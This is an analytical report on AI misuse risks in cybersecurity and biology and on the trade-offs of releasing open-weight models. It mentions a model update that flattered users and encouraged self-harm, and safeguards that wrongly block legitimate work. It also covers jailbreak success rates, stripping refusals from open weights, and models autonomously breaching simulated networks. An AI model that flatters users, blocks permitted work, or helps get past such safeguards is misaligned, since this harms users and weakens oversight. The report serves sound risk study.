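Most of the documented harm is theft, extortion and spying. India's cyber agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that caused unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). One criminal in Anthropic's September report wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data. Attackers at an energy company claimed they could remotely control car chargers in customers' homes. That comes closer to physical harm, but Anthropic reports none.

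No public case appears to have reached OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, or even California's much lower one for catastrophic risk. The 177 attacks recorded in 2026 would have had to cost more than $1.1 billion each on average to total $200 billion, which is roughly the least that would meet OpenAI's economic threshold. But total losses are unknown, because victims often keep attacks quiet and stolen state secrets have no market price.

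AI can increase cybercrime without making a catastrophe more likely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models that separate AI's effects on the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much harm follows. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt ten attacks a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is $100 million. If AI doubles both the number of criminals and the attacks each attempts, the yearly loss rises to $400 million, but each successful attack still costs $500,000.

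A catastrophe would probably require a change in the last factor, for example an attack that disables a power grid for weeks or spreads through software that most companies use. The public cases are mostly evidence about the first three factors. Evidence about the last comes mainly from tests such as AISI's industrial range, where a model succeeds with no one trying to stop it.

The nine models estimate each factor from benchmark scores, using the judgement of experts and of AI systems that simulate experts. One benchmark, Cybench, is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview to have essentially solved it, so it can no longer show how much more dangerous a newer AI model is.

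### Whether AI favours attack or defence

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that AI will help both attackers and defenders but may come to help attackers more. The most capable models are expensive to run because they need a lot of computing power, and a defender has to check everything an attacker might reach, while the attacker can concentrate on one part. If a thorough search for flaws costs $1,000 per program, a company with 1,000 programs would have to spend $1 million, but an attacker could pick one program and spend $1,000. The report also says AI could eventually automate entire attacks at a speed and scale that people can't match.

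The cost argument is weaker for software that many organisations share. If the maintainers of Linux pay for one search and fix the flaws it finds, they protect every user who installs the update, and any attacker who relied on those flaws has to find new ones. Defenders can also search in parallel, often with early access to the best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now give vetted defenders help they withhold from the public.

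Defenders are finding flaws faster with AI. Epoch AI's review cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that leading models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. AISI spent two weeks using models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

Repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* describes this as the industry's new bottleneck, since staff still have to confirm each flaw, then write, test and distribute a fix. By early November, Mozilla had released fixes for many, but not all, of the 81 Firefox flaws, and most organisations have fewer security staff than a browser maker.

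It is also unclear whether defenders can ever fix every flaw in a program. The curl result suggests that they might, at least for a small program that people have checked many times. But the 588 previously unknown flaws found in the Linux kernel, which experts have also examined for years, suggest that large programs still have many left and that each stronger model may uncover more.

Attackers have become faster too. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many systems whose owners haven't installed available fixes, or will be able to very soon. Installing fixes promptly would not stop every attack, because most intrusions by the criminal gang in Anthropic's report began with stolen passwords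 or access keys, which let attackers log in without exploiting a software flaw.

Detection may be defenders' best remaining advantage. Google's automated attackers were noisy, and Astra improved little at evading detection in Irregular's tests. But this advantage may not last, because the Russian-speaking espionage group used AI to check whether security products recognised its tools and to rebuild the ones they recognised. Most tests measure attack without defence, so they are a poor guide to the balance between the two.

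On this evidence, AI probably favours defenders when software is well maintained and updates automatically, and attackers when organisations are slow to install fixes or careless with passwords. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, defenders have roughly that long to fix the flaws a new closed model finds before attackers can run a comparable model on their own computers.

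## Safeguards on hosted models and what open release removes

Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model has to get past several safeguards, most of which run on the developer's servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), users can run the model without those servers and can also change the model itself.

### The layers around a hosted model

The innermost layer of safeguards is the model's training to refuse certain requests. Developers test this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards. In OpenAI's test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, and the other 8.5 per cent got through.

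But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one trick will usually resist similar ones. Even so, a developer can't rely on a refusal rate like this alone.

Classifiers are separate systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse. For Astra, OpenAI also improved how its safeguards take earlier conversations into account. This matters because someone could spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless.

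Developers also monitor accounts, because ten failed jailbreaks from one customer are a warning sign, even though the same number spread across ten customers may mean little. If OpenAI considers an account higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from it. Staff also look for past misuse and act against those responsible. A team on call day and night investigates newly discovered jailbreaks, and OpenAI retests old ones to make sure they still fail.

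Vetted access gives the riskiest functions only to people the developer has approved, as OpenAI does with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Anthropic similarly restricts some biological functions. In August 2026 it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. But according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Anthropic does not offer protein design and some other biological research abilities for general use in its most capable model.

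The other layers work only if the developer also protects the weights from theft. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model on private computers, where the developer's classifiers and account bans would not apply.

A competitor can also gain some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. Much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If so, security against theft protects a model's weights better than its abilities.

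### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards also block people with legitimate purposes, as OpenAI warned when it announced Astra's safeguards. Those safeguards may interrupt long-running agent tasks, among others. If the monitor that looks for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who use Astra through its programming interface, the task stops, so a company that leaves an agent running overnight could find in the morning that it stopped after the first hour.

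OpenAI published the refusal rate for jailbreaks in that announcement, but not the rate of wrongly blocked requests. Both rates matter because malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and almost 10,000 legitimate ones. A developer can block fewer legitimate requests by making the classifier less sensitive, but then more attacks get through. Applying stricter rules to suspicious accounts can ease this trade-off, since most customers never encounter those rules.

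Developers sometimes bar a whole line of work. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The decision followed reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Cryptographers who attack existing systems to replace the weak ones will lose a useful tool. But Anthropic could apply the block to models already in use, and it can lift it later.

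### What disappears when the weights are public

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After open release |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer can strengthen it | It comes with the model, but users can remove it |
| Classifiers | They check requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Account monitoring and bans | The developer can spot and exclude attackers | Users who run the model themselves need no account |
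| Vetted access | Only approved users get the riskiest functions | Everyone gets the same model |
| Protection from theft | It keeps attackers from running the model privately | It no longer serves a purpose |
| Later fixes and recall | The developer can change or withdraw the model | Existing copies stay in use |

The safeguard in the last row is the hardest to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, which makes it harder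 to find, and can publish a corrected version. But an attacker who prefers the old version has no reason to switch.

Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons missed contractors' conversations for almost a year. But Anthropic could close the gap once it found it, whereas a developer cannot fix copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

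People can remove the trained refusals from today's open-weight models, and with current methods developers can at best make this laborious.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still run classifiers and ban users. This protects its own service, but an attacker can go to a less careful host or run the model on private computers. For the same reason, nobody has a full picture of how people use these models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Casper and colleagues add that many people and companies, often in several countries, may modify an open-weight model in turn. If someone then uses the model to cause harm, it can be difficult to work out who made the change that enabled it.

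### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The developer of an open-weight model learns little from testing whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because attackers can modify it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers studied how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and did not release them.

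They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both areas. They also compared them with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The first comparison shows roughly how dangerous a modified gpt-oss could be, and the second shows what its release would add to the models attackers could already download.

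#### Biology

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one percentage point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. In four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

One written test on biological threats shows why the researchers didn't rely on refusals. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it declined to answer, but the modified version scored above the experts' score of 20 per cent.

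The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. The researchers had not modified the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model performed at or near the level of gpt-oss without modification or web access. These results are fairly good evidence that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download.

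The evidence that the open-weight model was safe in absolute terms is weaker. In July, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. Less than three weeks later, it released the open-weight model, which a skilled attacker could bring to about the level of o3. On a written test, o3 had matched a top team of virologists. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but the margin was small.

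#### Cybersecurity

In the cyber tests, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Modification raised the score on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each task to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

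Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. They should have been a warning about later models, because developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these weaknesses whether or not they care about hacking.

#### The release decision

The study's results were only one factor in judging whether gpt-oss had reached a threshold, since OpenAI also considers threat models and safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the results contributed to its decision to release the model. When Wallace and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they concluded that the net new harm from the release was "limited".

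They acknowledged that they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, for example because they gave the model only basic tools. They also warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach the High or Critical level even if no single release was a clear jump. Developers should therefore consider the total risk as well as the marginal risk that each release adds.

### How far open models have moved since

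Newer open-weight models are far more capable than those in the 2025 comparison, most clearly in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed AISI's 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models.

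Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits for a browser component. It did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest US models did so in 20 on average. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June with restricted access. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These results support the finding that the two are comparable, but there were too few attempts to show that Kimi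 is better.

Neither model could complete an attack on AISI's hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both compromised. AISI therefore concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while both have improved. A steady gap doesn't limit how capable open-weight models can become. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

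These simulated networks differ from the ones OpenAI used in 2025, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the change is still large. In August 2025 OpenAI's researchers could not get a modified gpt-oss to complete an attack without hints, and by December 2026 AISI had observed an unmodified open-weight model complete several.

Cost is unlikely to deter many attackers. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a full-length run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two Claude models. DeepSeek's model was also less capable, so its cost isn't directly comparable.

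All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's November comparison outscored human experts on a written test about dangerous pathogens, so the lead in biology that Wallace and colleagues measured for gpt-oss is no longer much of a guide to the choices an attacker has.

### Filtering dangerous material from training data

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous information, by finding hazardous material in the training data and removing it before training starts. This has an advantage over trying to erase the knowledge later, because it is hard to reliably remove what a trained model has learned.

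Filtering training data has had mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. They also report that filtering can make it harder to train a model to behave harmfully afterwards using a few examples. One filtering method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A model trained on less biology may be less useful to medical researchers.

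OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving a dataset may leave enough for a model to learn from. The researchers also suggest, more encouragingly, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

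Casper and colleagues think the details of filtering may explain why results differ. Removing material on an entire scientific field seems to give more lasting protection than removing a narrow topic. But developers often don't publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare their methods.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the open release would not advance what freely available models can do. In a rare comparison, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

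The cuts therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The new model was still far more capable than the older Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3 per cent of the tasks. The rest of the new model's development had raised its score by 57 percentage points, and the cuts lowered it by about 10.

Whether Moonshot achieved its aim depends on the test. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, so Kimi K3.1 Pro did not set a record for exploiting flaws. But on AISI's simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. Attacking a network takes planning and general programming skills as well as knowledge of exploits, and Moonshot had good reason to keep the planning and programming skills. It reported that the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

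A developer can remove much of virology from a model's training data and still have a good programming assistant. Filtering is harder in cybersecurity, mainly because the skills that help attackers overlap with those that programmers and defenders need. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem, and also ask whether models could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material and whether larger models will need more thorough filtering. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to train the model again.

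### What leading Chinese developers publish

Several of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which vary in how much they publish about misuse. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported strong coding results but none for cyber capabilities or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Outsiders had to find out for themselves what the model could do in those areas. Z.ai had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu. Those commitments call for a published framework, so leaving out test results doesn't necessarily break them.

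CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the US models.

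In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the US models with their classifiers on and GLM-5.2 without any. This matches what each kind of user gets, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 receives no classifiers that Z.ai can enforce. The tests favored GLM-5.2 in one respect, because CAISI left its trained refusals in place and an attacker could remove them.

Moonshot was more open about Kimi K3.1 Pro, disclosing both the data cuts and their modest effect. But these are the company's own figures, and developers' figures can be optimistic. For example, Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI measured it as significantly below Opus 4.6 on a new software test.

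Government testers have found that the refusals trained into Moonshot's models do little to stop cyber misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work that AISI and CAISI gave it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, but not often enough to hinder AISI's tests. An attacker may not need to remove these models' refusals to use them for cyber operations.

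Moonshot provided one useful safeguard by offering both models on its own servers before publishing the weights, with a planned gap of 11 or 12 days. During that gap, AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, four days before the weights were due. Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases of this kind because a developer can still change its plans if testers find something alarming. A week and a half is long enough for automated tests but far too short for a laboratory trial. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about a month after the model's weights.

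### Defences outside the model

Developers cannot restore the lost safeguards after an open release, so governments and other organisations need defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. These defences would also help against attackers who use stolen weights or hosted models whose safeguards fail.

In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against biological weapons. Owens reports that they aim to control access to dangerous information, make the necessary materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. A model can explain a procedure, but it can't supply the physical material. One established idea for restricting that material is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the request and the customer's identity before filling the order.

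The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected a large benefit from combining such checks with strong safeguards on models. The survey did not separate the two measures, so it can't show how much the checks would achieve alone. For open-weight models, the effect of the checks alone matters most, because the safeguards may be gone.

RAND also recommends protecting some biological datasets and design tools. Pharmaceutical companies already keep many of theirs private, but universities and research institutes often publish theirs so that others can build on them. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, acknowledges that restrictions could slow science and suggests tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. This resembles the vetted access that AI companies offer and has the same weakness, because it can't recall datasets that people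 have already downloaded.

Public health preparedness is another defence. It limits the damage once an outbreak starts, and RAND also treats it as a deterrent, because an attacker has less to gain if health services are likely to contain the disease. Guerra said that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology "have not yet been crossed", which would leave time to build these defences.

In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to fix flaws and improve basic security before open-weight models catch up. The simulated networks that Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into had no active defenders, and AISI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean the model could compromise a well-defended network. Monitoring a network and limiting what an intruder can reach may therefore stop attacks that succeed in tests, even before every flaw is fixed.

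For attacks at the level of Mythos 5, defenders had from June to November 2026 to prepare, and that time is now over.

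## Weighing the risks of open release against its benefits

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its safeguards and can't take the model back. The resulting harm depends partly on what attackers could already download. Supporters of open release often argue that its marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, is small. Critics reply that small increases in risk from many releases can add up to a large one.

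### Calculating marginal risk

A simple formula separates the estimates that go into marginal risk:

added harm = attempts × change in the chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each successful attack kills 10,000 people. An attempt's chance of success is 0.1 per cent without AI, 0.3 per cent with existing open-weight models, and 0.4 per cent with a new one.

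| New model compared with | Change in the chance of success | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing open-weight models | 0.1 percentage points | 20 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 |
| No AI | 0.3 percentage points | 20 × 0.003 × 10,000 = 600 |

The 200 deaths are an average over many possible years. The release would raise the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from about 5.8 to 7.7 per cent, so most years would still have no successful attack. Even a decade of attack counts would probably be too little data to show whether the estimate was right.

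The formula assumes that the release changes only the chance of success. If the release also prompted ten more groups to try, there would be 30 attempts, each with a 0.4 per cent chance of success, and 1,200 expected deaths a year. That would be 600 more than before the release, instead of the 200 more that the formula gives.

Nobody knows these numbers well. Laboratory trials have given only uncertain estimates of uplift, and expert forecasts of epidemics vary widely. But the formula helps people see what they disagree about. Two people may both call the risk low, one because they expect very few attempts and the other because they expect only a small change in the chance of success. New evidence about uplift should change only the second person's mind.

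### When the baseline moves

Suppose the existing models in the example came from two earlier releases, one of which raised the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and the other from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Each of the three developers could truthfully report that its release added 200 expected deaths a year. But the three releases together added 600 a year, a total that nobody had decided was acceptable.

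Competition makes risky open releases easier to justify. If two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same month, the second release adds almost no risk beyond the first, so each company can use the other's plans to justify its own.

Comparing against a fixed baseline, such as the world without AI, would show the total harm from all released models. But it would mislead a developer deciding whether to release one more. If three models together caused 600 deaths a year, withholding the third would prevent only 200, because attackers would still have the other two. A company deciding on one release needs the comparison with existing models, while a government deciding how capable open-weight models should become needs the total. A government could cap total harm, but it would then have to divide the permitted amount among competing developers.

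For most companies, the realistic alternative to publishing the weights is to offer the same model on their own servers. If the hosted version's safeguards worked perfectly, publishing the weights would add the full 200 deaths. If attackers could get past those safeguards often enough to raise their chance of success to 0.35 per cent, publishing the weights would add only 100. Weak safeguards on hosted models make open release look better only because they increase the deaths expected from hosting.

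The benefits of a release should also be measured against what is already available. If attackers gain little from a new model because they can already download a similar one, honest users may gain little for the same reason. A developer therefore can't fairly weigh the marginal risk of its release against the benefits of open-weight models in general.

### What open weights offer

Researchers who have the weights can retrain a model, study a version without refusals and examine its internal activity without the developer's permission. Much safety research depends on this kind of access. However, many releases that companies call open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can study the finished model but can't rebuild it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, that the word "open" often overstates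 how transparent a model is.

Open weights also help people whom a developer hasn't approved or who can't afford its prices. A small hospital can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own network without first joining a programme for vetted defenders. Özcan and colleagues cite figures from the code-sharing platform GitHub, which hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Many new contributors came from Asia, Africa and Latin America, though GitHub's report linked the growth in their numbers to open AI tools only indirectly.

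A large model costs money to run even when its weights are free. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), people can run Muse Spark Open at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Few households have such machines, so most users will probably reach the model through hosting companies, which compete on price.

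Running a model privately protects confidential data. A law firm can analyse its clients' files without sending them to anyone, whereas a customer of a hosted model has to trust the operator's promises.

The broadest argument for open release is that it helps prevent a concentration of power. In an August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions must control it, and argues that absolute power has not led to safe outcomes in the past. If one company or government controlled the only very capable models, it could decide who may use them and for what. Open-weight models make such control harder.

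The argument that open release helps defenders as well as attackers is serious, but it is stronger for some threats than for others. When both sides have a good model, defenders can use theirs to fix software. If someone releases a dangerous biological virus, other people's access to the same model doesn't stop the virus from spreading, though that access might speed up work on a vaccine.

### What hosted access could supply

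Developers could provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights. Under structured access, a developer lets approved people do specific things with a model, such as retrain it or examine its internal activity, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

| Benefit | What people can measure | Could structured access supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Publications and discoveries, but rarely the harm they prevent | Mostly, if researchers get deep access and can publish unwelcome results |
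| Help for defenders | Flaws found and fixed | Mostly, for defenders who can get approval |
| Cheaper access | Prices, downloads and projects | Partly, through free or subsidised accounts |
| Privacy | Whether data leaves the user's computers | Partly, through encryption and contracts |
| Less concentrated power | Market shares, but not the value of preventing abuse | Hardly, because the developer still decides who gets access |

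In the essay, Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, and personal agents whose data nobody else can see, much like encrypted messages on WhatsApp. Meta could offer both as hosted services without publishing its weights. But users would have to rely on Meta to keep offering them, and a company can withdraw a free service much more easily than a model people have already downloaded.

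Nobody seems to have measured the total benefit of open-weight models well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of their economic effects, so they turned to related evidence. One study estimated that open science initiatives are worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another projected that open-source software would add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. Open-source software is a loose guide to the value of open-weight models, because people have built on it for decades and a model may be obsolete within a year. These studies also don't show how much of the value would disappear if people could use the same models only through a developer's servers.

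### How the frameworks do the weighing

Under its framework, Google can publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It would normally protect such weights from theft. The exception covers even models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, for which the framework otherwise recommends exceptional security.

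Google gives no method for measuring the benefits. For misuse, the exception replaces only the security requirement, so Google still has to find that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of an outside release to an acceptable level. That is hard to show if users can remove the safeguards. Google could more easily point to a similar public model with few safeguards, which it treats as a reason to consider the added risk low. An open release by a rival could therefore help Google justify one of its own.

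OpenAI treats publishing a model's weights as a change in deployment, so it may have to reassess an existing model before releasing its weights. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI's allowance for rivals is narrower than Google's, because OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if they remain more protective than the rival's and it shares information to support this claim. If a rival published the weights of a High model, OpenAI could loosen the filters on its own hosted model and still be more protective. It could hardly meet the condition if it published the weights of a High model too, because neither company could then control what users did. But the condition still allows a gradual decline. If the least careful company lowered its standards every year, OpenAI could do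 the same and keep its safeguards slightly more protective.

Meta's rule leaves less room for weighing risks against benefits. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* classifies a model as high-risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes Meta has described. Meta will release such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", and the table that sets out this rule has no exception for large benefits. Before an open release, Meta assumes that attackers can retrain the model, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the model's maximum capabilities.

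Meta also tests comparable models, including other companies', mainly to put its own results in context. In some of its cyber scenarios, Meta assesses whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without any frontier AI, so a rival's dangerous model would not make Meta's own model acceptable under that test.

Another part of the policy is less suited to open release. For models above moderate risk, Meta's example criteria in biology include refusing or safely answering at least 80 per cent of requests on the *BioTIER* test, and at least 40 per cent when testers use typical attacks. Those scores are weak evidence of how an open-weight model will behave after release, because users can train it to stop refusing.

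### Meta's recent releases

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept the first Muse Spark model proprietary in April 2026, promising open models later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, and Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far.

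Meta has not released the weights of its strongest model. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. This fits an early forum commentary on the first version of the company's policy, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, which took the policy to mean that Meta wouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself, so the decision is only weak evidence that the policy works.

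Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had received additional safety training and met the release thresholds of a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It published detailed results in a model card, with a full evaluation report to follow. That is more than it published in 2025, when it released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own framework, as Özcan and colleagues noted. But because the weights are already public, Meta can no longer withhold the model if an outside expert finds a serious mistake in the full report.

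### Open weights in EU and US law

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption therefore applies only to models below the frontier. Developers of very capable open-weight models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, just as developers of hosted models do.

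The EU's Code of Practice acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it therefore encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model. The Code doesn't ban open release, but a company that has signed it must find every risk acceptable before proceeding, and open-weight developers have fewer ways to reduce a risk they find too high.

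The United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. In 2024, the Department of Commerce had recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights without restricting the weights for now. Testing under the executive order of June 2026 is voluntary.

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to large frontier developers whether or not they publish their weights. It also limits the argument that a new model adds little marginal risk, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't count another foundation model as an alternative source of information. A developer therefore can't disregard dangerous advice from a new open-weight model on the grounds that people can already download an older model that gives the same advice. Under Google's framework, by contrast, the older model's availability would count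 in the new model's favour.

A company that releases a model can also set conditions in its licence. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open lets many developers use the model for free, with some commercial limits. But a licence won't deter someone who is planning a mass killing, and a company may also struggle to enforce one against a government. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's earlier models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

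### The case for judging only what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the best-known argument for judging open release by its marginal risk. They objected that misuse studies often showed that an open model could help someone do harm, but not that it helped more than a search engine or a hosted model would. They asked researchers to name the threat, describe the risks and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Much of the research they reviewed left out some of these steps.

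A model's ability can be dangerous in principle and still change little in practice. If a model writes a convincing fraudulent email, the attacker still has to get it past spam filters and the security features of the victim's computer. Restricting the model would sacrifice benefits of open release, and better filters might prevent more harm.

They found considerable marginal risk from open models that create sexual images of people without their consent. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use AI too. Their method has held up better than their judgement about software flaws. Open-weight models can now attack small simulated networks from start to finish, so anyone who relies on the 2024 finding needs to repeat the analysis.

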